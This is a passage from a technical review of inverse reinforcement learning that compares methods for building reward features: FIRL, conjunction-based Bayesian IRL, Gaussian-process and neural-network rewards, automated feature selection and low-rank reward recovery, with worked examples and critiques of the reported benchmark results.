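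| 0.51 | Not less than 9 cells from colour 3 |

The first two features are exactly the conjunctions in the true reward. Colour 3 has no effect on the true reward, but it appears in the other two features even though the prior favours few components. The true penalty is twice as large as the bonus. In the learned reward, the penalty is about 2.2 times as large as the bonus when an object of colour 3 is less than 9 cells away, and about 1.3 times as large otherwise.

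Choi and Kim then used a highway much like the one on which FIRL had done well. The car could drive at four speeds in three lanes, and its lane and speed changes failed 30% of the time. The other vehicles all drove at speed 1. Each was either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The expert drove as fast as possible but avoided speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. It demonstrated this for 200 time steps.

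This highway has 31 components: four for the speed, three for the lane and 24 for the distance to the nearest vehicle of each type, at six thresholds per type. Only the four speed components and the two for a police car and a police motorcycle within a distance of 2 matter to this expert. The expert's rule contains an "or", because either vehicle is a reason to slow down, but a conjunction can still express it by using negation, as in "speed 4, and no police car within 2, and no police motorcycle within 2".

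Their method again beat FIRL, though the Gaussian-process method did slightly better than both. FIRL failed to find good features, and its learned reward looked very different from the true one. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since the expert's rule is almost the same as the outlaw's. The random failures, the amount of data or the settings could each explain the difference. In both cases, though, the researchers who ran the comparison found that their own method beat the one they compared it with, and FIRL's success on the highway its inventors used did not carry over to a closely related one.

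### Conjunctions on taxi routes

Choi and Kim's last test used 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, on a map with 20,531 road segments. The components described each road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The comparison did not include FIRL, which was hard to adapt to trips with different destinations.

| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route distance predicted |
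|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set by counting feature visits | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Earlier Bayesian IRL, components only | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| Bayesian IRL with conjunctions | 86.28% | 48.70% |

The last two rows best indicate what the conjunctions contributed, since Choi and Kim developed both methods and the earlier one gives each component a single weight. The later method gained 1.3 points on turns and 1.8 points on distance, and the distance gain is within about two standard errors of zero. Switching from maximum entropy IRL to the earlier Bayesian method, with the same components, changed both measures by more than four points.

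Only three of the nine learned features combine components, which helps to explain the small gain. One of those three penalises every turn on a highway except a soft right, which would usually be an exit. This rule is sensible, and a linear reward could not represent it, but the learned feature also includes the redundant condition that the highway isn't a secondary street. The largest penalty, −2.40, was on hard left turns.

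The drivers also seemed to prefer primary streets to highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to short trips, averaging only 2.27 miles. No component recorded trip length, so the algorithm could only learn a general preference. The learned reward would therefore penalize the highway even on a long trip to the airport, where the same drivers might well want to use it.

### What the designer still chooses

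Choi and Kim criticise standard IRL because its result is "highly dependent on the selection of features". Their method reduces that dependence but doesn't remove it, since they assume that an expert in the task supplies every component that might affect the reward. If the designer of the highway had forgotten to distinguish police from civilian vehicles, no conjunction of the remaining components could express that distinction, and the learner would have to attribute the driver's slowing down to something else.

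The designer also decides how finely to measure each property. On Choi and Kim's highway, the distance components stop at 5, so the learner can only approximate the preference of a driver who slows down 8 units away from a police car. A designer who thinks of the comparison "faster than the car ahead" can make it a single component. Otherwise, expressing it takes a separate conjunction for each combination of the two cars' speeds, and this highway had no components for the other car's speed.

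The components also limit where the learned reward can be used. Levine and colleagues claim that FIRL's features let a reward transfer to any new environment where the components are well defined. A rule about the right lane has an obvious meaning on another three-lane highway, but on a single-track road someone would have to decide what, if anything, counts as the right lane.

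## Letting the reward be a nonlinear function of the features

FIRL and Choi and Kim's method both build features out of yes-or-no tests, so the rewards they learn are constant within regions and jump between them. A driver's unease about a police car might grow gradually as the car gets closer, which such tests can only approximate in steps. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduces GPIRL, an algorithm that leaves the designer's features as they are and lets the reward be almost any smooth function of them. It also estimates how much each feature matters.

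### Gaussian processes and relevance weights

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of states, it treats the rewards as normally distributed around zero, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states. If the states have features x and y, GPIRL's basic kernel is

k(x, y) = β exp( −½ [ λ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² ] ).

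Here β sets how widely rewards vary overall, and λ₁ to λₖ are relevance weights, one for each feature.

Suppose the distance to the nearest police car has a relevance weight of 1 and the distance to the nearest motorcycle has a weight of 0.001. If two states differ only by 3 units in the distance to a police car, their rewards have a correlation of e^(−4.5), or about 0.01, so they can be completely different. If the states differ only by 3 units in the distance to a motorcycle, the correlation is 0.996, so the rewards must be almost equal. A relevance weight of zero removes a feature from the reward.

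GPIRL describes the reward by its values at a limited number of support points, known in the literature as inducing points. Levine and colleagues used the feature values of every state on the demonstrated paths and added some random states. Elsewhere, the reward is the process's best estimate from those values:

r(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ u.

The list u contains the rewards at the support points X, K contains the kernel values between every pair of support points, and k(x, X) contains the kernel values between x and each support point. If there is a single support point with a reward of 1, and the relevance weight is 1, the reward is 0.61 one unit from that point, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. With more support points, the reward can rise and fall as often as needed to fit the demonstrations.

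### Fit and simplicity

Ordinary Gaussian-process regression starts from observed outputs, but an IRL learner observes only actions. GPIRL therefore has to find the rewards u as well as β and the relevance weights. It looks for the values that maximise

log P(D | r) + log P(u, λ, β).

The first term measures how well the reward r explains the demonstrations D, using the same model of an imperfect expert as maximum entropy IRL. The second is a preference for simple rewards. Leaving out a constant and a prior on the kernel's settings, it equals

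−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K|,

where |K| is the determinant of K. A made-up case with two support points and β = 1 shows how this term decides whether a feature is relevant. The points differ in one feature. A low relevance weight might give their rewards a correlation of 0.9, and a high one might give 0.1.

| | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low relevance (correlation 0.9) | +0.30 | −9.17 |
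| High relevance (correlation 0.1) | −0.90 | −1.11 |

If equal rewards explain the demonstrations, the learner scores higher by giving the feature a low relevance weight. If explaining them requires opposite rewards, a low weight greatly reduces the score, so the learner raises the weight.

Without further precautions, the score rises without limit as every relevance weight and every reward shrinks to zero, because |K| also goes to zero. FIRL also has to exclude this trivial solution, a reward of zero everywhere. In ordinary regression the observed outputs rule it out. Levine and colleagues avoid it by treating the positions of the support points as slightly uncertain and by penalising kernels under which one point's reward completely determines another's. A further penalty, the sum of log(λ + 1) over the features, pushes the relevance weights of useless features towards zero.

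### The objectworld test

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on objectworld, the 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects that Choi and Kim later used. Every object has an inner and an outer colour, and the features are the distances from a cell to the nearest object of each inner colour and each outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and any other outer colours do not affect the reward.

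No weighted sum of the distances can represent this reward. Take the positive reward as 1 and the negative one as −1. Near colour 1, moving from far away to near colour 2 raises the reward by 2, but far from colour 1 the same move changes nothing. In a weighted sum, the effect of one feature can't depend on another, so the quantity

R(near 1, near 2) − R(near 1, far from 2) − R(far from 1, near 2) + R(far from 1, far from 2)

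is always zero. For the true reward it is 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. Any weighted sum must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of the four cases. Replacing each distance with a set of yes-or-no features, as the researchers did in half of their tests, doesn't help, because a weighted sum of those has the same limitation.

The demonstrations were eight steps long and came from an expert who sometimes made mistakes. Levine and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward it lost, as Choi and Kim later did, and repeated each test in eight random grids. They also applied each learned reward, without new demonstrations, to four transfer environments with the objects in new places.

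With two colours, they varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128. With 16 or more, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true one. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 steps, while the grid has 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL did equally well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. At 12 colours, the yes-or-no version has 768 features, two of which would be enough to describe the reward.

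Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL also improved with more demonstrations, but GPIRL consistently beat both. A prior that pushes small weights towards zero helped maximum entropy IRL with the distractors but couldn't make its reward nonlinear. FIRL can represent the true reward, but it assumes the expert is optimal. In the example Levine and colleagues show, it learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been correct.

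GPIRL's inventors ran this comparison, and they say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. Choi and Kim had less reason to favour GPIRL, and it was the Gaussian-process method that did well in their tests.

### What the transfer environments show

In the training grid, a learner can score well by rewarding closeness to a distractor that happens to lie near the best cells, just as the motorcycle happened to be behind the expert's car. In a transfer environment, the distractor is somewhere else, and the learner still heads toward it.

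The highway tests show how far the two scores can differ. The expert drove as fast as possible except near police vehicles, a rule Choi and Kim later used too. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training highway but far better in the transfer environments. The earlier methods had learned rewards that worked on the training highway without capturing the expert's rule. With continuous distances, the linear methods did poorly even on the training highway.

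Levine and colleagues then replaced the simulated expert with 2 to 16 human demonstrations of the same rule, and GPIRL again learned the intended policy more accurately than the other methods. It did about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations, which suggests that the maximum entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But the researchers had given the drivers the rule and had also supplied features for speed and distance to police vehicles, so the feature list was not missing anything relevant.

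### Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept maximum entropy IRL but computed the reward with a neural network. The network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. One such unit is enough for the driver who speeds only away from the police:

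r = fast − 3 · max(0, fast + police − 1).

The unit is active only when both features equal 1, so it computes the conjunction "fast and near police". FIRL would have to construct this conjunction in a separate step, whereas a network can learn it along with the reward.

Training needs the gradient of the log-likelihood L with respect to the network's weights θ. By the chain rule, it is

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s ( μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)] ) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

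μ_D(s) is how often the expert visits state s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the learner is expected to visit it under its current reward. The first factor, the difference between the two, determines whether the state's reward should go up or down. Standard backpropagation computes the second factor, which is how each weight affects that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the second factor is just φ(s), and the formula becomes the expert's feature counts minus the learner's expected counts, as in the original method.

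Suppose the weight that is −3 in the example is still −1, and the learner's expected rate of speeding near police is 0.3 times per trip, while the expert's is 0.1. The expert's rate minus the learner's is −0.2. The gradient for this weight is −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, so it becomes more negative. The gradient for the police feature's weight inside the unit is −0.2 × (−1) × 1 = 0.2, so that weight rises and the unit responds more strongly to police cars. Both changes reduce the reward for speeding near police.

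Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on objectworld, with an expert who acted at random 30% of the time. GPIRL learned a good reward from a few demonstrations, while the network needed more to match it. They plotted both curves but didn't state how many demonstrations the network needed to catch up, so the only firm figure for either method is the 16 demonstrations in GPIRL's original test. The network also overfit slightly more than GPIRL as the number of distractors grew. Unlike GPIRL, it has no separate relevance weight for switching off a useless feature.

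### When similar states have opposite rewards

The network did better than GPIRL on a second test, binaryworld, reversing the order from the first. Every cell in binaryworld is red or blue, and the nine features record the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the network learned this reward accurately, while GPIRL needed many more demonstrations and gave poor estimates for unseen patterns.

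This happens because GPIRL's kernel assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and here that assumption is badly wrong. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn a reward of 1 into −1, while two patterns with four blue cells each can differ in eight of the nine cells and still have the same reward. The relevance weights can't correct for this, because all nine features matter equally.

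Choi and Kim's method also did poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the method needing 512 conjunctions, one for each possible pattern, though conjunctions for the 252 patterns with a nonzero reward would be enough. A designer who thought to count the blue cells could have solved the problem with a linear reward on two features, "exactly four blue cells" and "exactly five blue cells".

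Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, kept the Gaussian process but put another in front of it to convert the original features into new coordinates, from which the reward is computed. In binaryworld, states with equal rewards were thoroughly mixed in the original features but formed clear clusters in the new coordinates. GPIRL and the two-layer method both performed satisfactorily in the training grid, but the two-layer method was much better in transfer environments. It also beat GPIRL on objectworld and on a simulated highway, though Jin and colleagues did not compare it with Wulfmeier and colleagues' network.

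### Costs of the extra flexibility

Letting the reward be nonlinear adds little when a weighted sum of the designer's features can already express it. Levine and colleagues expected maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL in that case. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) applies both linear and Gaussian-process rewards to continuous movement. It found that the linear version needed fewer examples when suitable features were available, while the Gaussian-process version could work with much less expressive features.

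The search for the best reward also becomes less reliable, because the optimization problems in GPIRL and neural networks are not convex, unlike the linear maximum entropy problem, and the search can get stuck in an inferior solution. For continuous features, GPIRL uses a kernel that stretches one part of each feature's range, so that the reward can change sharply there and stay nearly flat elsewhere. If the stretched part becomes narrow before the learner has found the right place for it, the gradient with respect to its position falls almost to zero and the search stalls. Levine and colleagues therefore restarted the search from several random points.

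Computation time also limits GPIRL, which has to invert the matrix K at every step of the search. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of support points, so using all 1,024 cells of objectworld would take about 512 times as long as using 128. In principle, a reward with two flat regions needs only two well-placed points, but a reward like binaryworld's needs a great many. A trained network takes the same time to compute a reward however many demonstrations it learned from. Both methods still require the repeated planning that slows the earlier ones during training.

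Both kinds of reward are also harder to interpret than a list of weights. GPIRL's relevance weights show which features matter but not whether the expert likes or dislikes them, because they have no sign. Like ordinary weights, they depend on the features' units. A network's weights are even harder to interpret because each one's effect depends on the others.

The flexibility of GPIRL and of the neural-network learners that Benac and colleagues tested does not make up for a missing feature, because both give the same reward to any two states with identical features.

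### Nonlinear rewards that people can read

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) try to make nonlinear rewards easier to inspect by describing the reward with a single learned point θ in the space of features. A state's reward is −½d², where d is its distance from θ, so the reward needs only one parameter per feature. In ordinary flat space this reward is still a sum of separate effects, one per feature, so they measure d in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the effect of one feature depends on the others.

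They measure this dependence with the same four-part sum that rules out a linear reward for objectworld, setting each feature to 0.9 or 0.1. With two features and θ at (1, 1), the sum is exactly 0 in flat space and about 0.13 in hyperbolic space with curvature −1.

On a 32-by-32 objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards beat both a linear reward and a neural network, in training and in four transfer environments. Rusu and colleagues did not include GPIRL in the comparison. They then used recordings of visitors walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, with the visitor's position and distances to 13 exhibits as features. The best hyperbolic reward predicted the visitors' paths more accurately than the network did, with 15 parameters instead of 1,601. However, the test used only four visits, and the training set of 18 was so small that it probably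 disadvantaged the larger model.

Across the 78 pairs of exhibits, the strength of the learned interaction correlated at 0.52 with the extent to which visitors who came close to one exhibit also came close to the other. For the network, the correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance. A linear reward has no interactions to correlate, so Rusu and colleagues' report that it showed no such relationship is not evidence against it.

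The reward can also be written as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write Python functions that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others. The language model then revises the best functions using examples they score wrongly. On four simulated walking robots, the results were close to those of methods that learn neural-network rewards from 200 demonstrations. GRACE did better on a four-legged robot (average scores of 5,707 and 6,085 with two language models, against 5,521 for the best of the other methods) and worse on a humanoid (5,809 and 5,921, against 6,521). A person can read and check the finished code, but finding it took about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot.

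A designer can also simplify a reward after learning it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Jenner and Gleave that converts a learned reward into a sparser or smoother one, with limits on what the conversion can change. The survey also covers rewards represented as decision trees, in which a person can follow the tests that lead to each value.

Some researchers still prefer a weighted sum of features. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) acknowledges that a weighted sum is more restrictive than a neural network but uses one for robot movement because people can interpret the weights and standard control software can use the learned function directly.

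## Selecting features automatically for pendulum, cart-pole and acrobot

A weighted sum can express fairly complicated preferences if its features are nonlinear. For example, with the square of an angle as a feature, a linear reward can penalise leaning in either direction, and a person can still read the weights. It is hard to know which squares and products to include. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates a long list of candidates mechanically, chooses among them with a statistical test, and fits the weights by maximum entropy IRL. FIRL also builds its own features, but from components supplied by a designer, whereas this method starts from the state variables.

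Their experiment also measures, more generally, how much the results depend on the feature list, because it compares five lists while keeping the demonstrations and the learning algorithm the same.

### Products of state variables

For a state with d variables, the candidate features are the variables and the product of every pair, including each variable's square. That makes d + d(d+1)/2 candidates. The three test tasks come from Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments that the Farama Foundation maintains.

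- **Pendulum:** swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The state is the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity, which gives 9 candidates.
- **Cart-pole:** push a cart left or right to balance the pole on top of it. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, which gives 14 candidates.
- **Acrobot:** swing a hanging two-link arm until its tip passes a target height, using a motor only at the joint between the links. The state is the cosine and sine of both angles and the two angular velocities, which gives 27 candidates.

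The raw variables aren't enough for cart-pole. A reward equal to a weight times the pole's angle always favours leaning one way, but the aim is to keep the pole upright. Matching the expert's average angle doesn't help either, because a pole that falls left in half the episodes and right in the other half also averages zero. The squared angle distinguishes these falls from balancing.

In acrobot, the height of the tip depends on both angles:

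height = −cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = −cos θ₁ − cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The raw variables can't express this as a weighted sum, but the candidates can, using one variable and two products.

The Farama Foundation defines the true pendulum reward as −(θ² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²), where θ is the angle from upright. The candidate features include the squared velocity but not the squared angle, though 2(1 − cos θ) is close to the squared angle near the top (0.245 compared with 0.25 at half a radian). The learner can't penalise torque because it isn't part of the state, but the torque penalty in the true reward never exceeds 0.004 per step.

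Baimukashev and colleagues also give a general argument for these candidates. The covariance of any two state variables is

Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[sᵢsⱼ] − E[sᵢ] E[sⱼ].

If the learner matches the expert on every candidate feature, it matches E[sᵢ], E[sⱼ] and E[sᵢsⱼ], so its states have the same mean and covariance as the expert's. The case i = j gives the variances.

They can still differ in other ways. For example, a pole that leans one degree left half the time and one degree right the other half has the same mean and variance as one whose lean follows a bell curve centered on upright with a standard deviation of one degree. The proof also requires the full list of candidate features, because once the learner drops one, it no longer has to match that feature's average.

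### Ranking the candidates

In maximum entropy IRL, a trajectory's log-probability rises with its reward, so a feature that belongs in the reward should help predict how probable the trajectory is. The method uses this to rank candidate features before learning any weights.

1. Estimate how common each state is by placing a small Gaussian bump on every state in the demonstrations and averaging the bumps. The estimate is high where recorded states are crowded together.
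2. For each trajectory, add up the logarithms of these estimates to get its approximate log-probability.
3. Add up each candidate along each trajectory, and measure how well these totals predict the log-probabilities.
4. Keep the candidates that predict best.
5. Fit their weights by maximum entropy IRL, training a new policy with a standard reinforcement learning routine at each update.

The measure in step 3 is the F-statistic. For a single feature with correlation r across N trajectories, it equals

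F = r²(N − 2) / (1 − r²).

With 200 trajectories, a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 66, and a correlation of 0.1 gives a score of 2. The method scores each candidate once and never tries out combinations, so doubling the list only doubles the work. (The paper prints the weight update in step 5 with a minus sign, which would move the weights the wrong way. The group's next paper has a plus.)

### Five feature lists compared

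Baimukashev and colleagues trained expert policies on the true rewards and recorded 200 trajectories each for pendulum and cart-pole and 100 for acrobot. They gave the learner only these trajectories, then scored its policies on the true reward. They made the hand-picked list of features using their knowledge of the tasks and refined it by trial and error.

| Feature list | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
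|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state variables | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Random features | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| Selected by the method | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

A cart-pole policy earns 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 500. An acrobot policy loses 1 for each step until the tip reaches the target, and a score of −500 means the tip never reached it.

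The hand-picked features worked only on the pendulum. On cart-pole, the pole stayed up for less than a fifth of the time limit, and the acrobot never reached its target. Using every candidate feature failed only on cart-pole. The improvement on acrobot therefore came from having more candidate features, and selecting among them did not raise the score further.

On the pendulum, the selected, hand-picked and complete feature lists lead to average rewards within 7 points of each other. The policy trained on the true reward has a standard deviation of 88.7. If the others vary as much, an average of ten runs is uncertain by about 28 points, so these differences are too small to matter. The 2.3-point gap between the selected and complete lists on acrobot is also too small to matter. Discarding candidate features raises the reward substantially only on cart-pole.

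Baimukashev and colleagues also compared the states each policy visited with the expert's, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of points would have to move, on average, to coincide with another. On both pendulum and acrobot, they found a considerably smaller distance with the selected features than with the full list, and they suggest that noise and chance correlations misled the learner when it had more features. In theory, training on the full list should have matched the expert's mean and covariance, so the larger distance may mean that training never reached that match.

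The paper describes the selected list's results as sufficient on all three tasks. That is generous, because they fell below the usual passing scores for cart-pole (475, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page) and acrobot (−100). The selected list's acrobot policy also took nearly twice as many steps as the one trained on the true reward.

Cart-pole may also have been difficult for a reason unrelated to selection. The candidates include no constant, so no weighted sum of them equals the true reward of 1 per step. If the reward consists only of penalties on squared angles and speeds, the learner is penalized at every imperfect step until the pole falls. A learner that can't yet balance well may therefore get a higher total reward by letting the pole fall at once. In the other two tasks, the candidates can form a constant because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

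The table gives no measure of variation for any of the five lists. The paper says each figure averages ten test runs with different starting conditions, but cart-pole and acrobot scores are whole numbers, so ten runs can't average 114.71 or −132.32. There must have been more runs or some further averaging. But more runs of a finished policy would not show how much the result depends on luck in training. The paper does not mention repeating the training, so the score of 114.71 could come from one bad training run.

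The comparison is also weak evidence against hand-picked features in general. The researchers who invented the selection method also wrote the hand-picked list, and the paper doesn't report what was on it. The formula for the acrobot's height is in the task's documentation, so another engineer might well have included it.

### Weaknesses of the ranking

Baimukashev and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of individual states, which treats the states as independent. They do this to avoid assumptions about how the environment works, but independence is also a strong assumption. Shuffling the states of a trajectory leaves its estimated probability unchanged, even if no pendulum could move in that order.

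The estimate also can't separate the expert's preferences from the effects of the environment. Every acrobot episode begins with both links hanging almost straight down, so those states are common in the demonstrations even though the expert is trying to leave them. Episodes also vary in length, because the acrobot expert reaches the target sooner in some than in others. Both the log-probability and the total of any squared feature depend on the number of steps, so a squared feature can rank highly just because its total reflects the episode's length.

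Scoring candidates one at a time misses features that matter only together. Suppose the log-probability depends on the difference between two features that have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Each feature explains only 5% of the variation on its own, but together they explain all of it. A third feature that explains 10% by coincidence would rank above both. Scoring features separately can also select duplicates. Length and fuel in the petrol car would get identical scores and take up two places on the list.

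*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* selects features while fitting the weights, rather than scoring them separately. It penalizes both the absolute and the squared size of each change in the weights, which encourages the learner to change only the most important ones. Whether a feature is selected then depends on how much it helps explain the demonstrations alongside the others.

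A more serious problem is that an important feature may not vary at all. A careful driver never collides, so the collision total is zero in every demonstration and can't predict anything. The ranking would therefore discard it, even though the driver cares most about avoiding collisions.

None of this prevented good results on three small tasks with simple rewards and at most six state variables. The pendulum has only 9 candidate features, so a fairly crude ranking may be good enough there.

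### Readable rewards for simulated robots

The group's follow-up changes the ranking and uses harder tasks. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, estimate the probability of each state given the one before it:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ [ log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ) ].

Shuffling a trajectory now changes its score, but the density is harder to estimate, since a robot with 17 state variables requires one over 34 variables. The result still mixes the expert's choices with the robot's physics, because both determine which state comes next.

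The method also adds trajectories from a half-trained policy and gives them low log-probabilities, drawn from the range of the lowest tenth of the expert's. This partly solves the problem of features that never vary in the expert's trajectories. In a driving task, for example, if the half-trained driver collides and the expert doesn't, the collision feature becomes informative.

The candidates now include products of three variables, so 17 variables give 1,139 candidates, and there are only 150 demonstrations. Baimukashev and colleagues still score the candidates one at a time because an ordinary regression on all of them would overfit. They argue that fitting the weights later will account for interactions, but that step can't restore a feature that the ranking has dropped.

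The four tasks use simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward and lose reward for using high torque. The learner sees neither the robot's forward position nor its torques, so it must rely on related quantities such as velocity. The table gives average true rewards over ten trajectories, with three random seeds. AIRL learns a neural-network reward by training it to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

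| Robot | Raw variables | Random | Hand-made | AIRL | Selected | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,222 | 471 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,157 | 46 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,923 | −213 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | −777 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The selected features produced the highest average score among the learned rewards on every robot, and the gains on the hopper and walker are large compared with the variation between runs. On the ant, the standard deviations for the raw variables, the selected features and the expert are all close to 1,000, so their order means little. The hand-made lists again did poorly, scoring below the raw variables on two robots.

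The comparison with neural-network rewards is less convincing. In the follow-up, GAIL, a method related to AIRL, scored 628 on the hopper and −389 on the ant. Sapora and colleagues later got 1,902 and 3,871 from GAIL with only ten demonstrations. Their policy trained on the true ant reward scored 6,239, about three times the score of the follow-up's ant expert. The two studies may have used different settings, but the gaps suggest that the competing methods and the ant expert performed well below their potential in the follow-up.

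The learned rewards have between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 in the networks. The half-cheetah's reward has 12 terms. Forward speed has a weight of 1.59 on its own and also appears in five of the other terms, which makes sense because the robot is supposed to run. Other terms are harder to interpret, such as −0.83 times the product of three different state variables. Over 150 trajectories, this reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward.

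A person can also edit such a reward. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on forward speed, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered the speed to 0.09. Both changes were in the intended direction, but they were smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the method with real robots, human demonstrations or images.

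### Recovering features from a changing reward

A learner can try to infer the features instead of choosing them from a list. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for experts whose preferences change over time. It assumes that there are only a few features and that they stay the same while their weights change.

Suppose an animal in a small grid gradually loses its thirst and wants to go home. Its rewards at four moments might be as follows.

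| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Water | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column is a weighted sum of two features, "at home" and "at the water". The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others, and here it is 2. A low-rank reward therefore needs few features, however many states and moments there are.

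For a maximum entropy expert, the rewards that explain a given behaviour all have the form

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s),

where πₜ is the expert's policy at time t and ν can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end. This is the same freedom that the function h gave earlier. Shehab and colleagues look for the ν that gives the reward table the lowest rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead. The rank counts the table's nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly it varies in each independent direction, and the nuclear norm adds them up. This turns the search into a convex problem.

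The solution determines which rewards the features can express but not the features themselves. In the example, "at home or at the water" and "at home minus at the water" would work just as well as the original pair. Before Shehab and colleagues could compare the recovered features with the true ones, they had to align the recovered features using the true features, which are not available in a real application.

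The assumption also doesn't help separate features when the expert's preferences are constant. Every column of the table is then identical, so the rank is at most 1 and the single recovered "feature" is the whole reward. The method would not have found separate features for distance and collisions in Abbeel and Ng's drivers.

Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with a home cell and a water cell, using 50 time steps and randomly drifting weights. They used the learned reward to plan in two transfer environments, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The score is the average log-likelihood of optimal behaviour under each policy, so values closer to zero are better.

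| Source of the policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Earlier method for drifting weights | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Original policy, not replanned | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward came closest to the true reward in both environments. Even with the true features, maximum entropy IRL did worse than reusing the original policy because its constant reward couldn't account for the changes.

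For this test, however, the learner was given the expert's exact policy and the rules of the original grid. Estimating the policy from demonstrations can take a lot of data. In the same paper, a companion method for detecting sudden changes in the reward needed eight million trajectories to find all five changes reliably on a grid of the same size, and found about one with 200,000.

### Asking for more informative demonstrations

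*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) puts more emphasis on collecting better evidence about features. It still uses a linear reward, with features that a person, a learning algorithm or a language model can supply. The robot identifies the features it learned too little about from the first demonstrations, explains this to the person, and asks for demonstrations that address them. This could let it learn the weight of a feature that never varied in the original data, provided the feature is already among those supplied.

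More demonstrations of the same kind may not be enough. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), robots learn features from a person's corrections to their movements. In one test scene with a laptop and a cup, the intended feature concerned only the laptop. None of the models learned this from the corrections, and all gave high values to the area where both objects had started. The researchers therefore also study teaching in which the person changes the scene instead of the robot's path. If the laptop moves and the cup stays, the intended feature and the learned one no longer predict the same values.

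## A robot arm that detects a missing feature and is taught it

A person working next to a robot may discover a gap in its feature list only when the robot does something they dislike, such as carrying coffee over a laptop. They can push the arm onto a better path, but the robot has to interpret the push using the features it already has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes an arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate whether any weights on its features could explain the push, and learn less from it if none can.

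### Estimating how well the features explain a push

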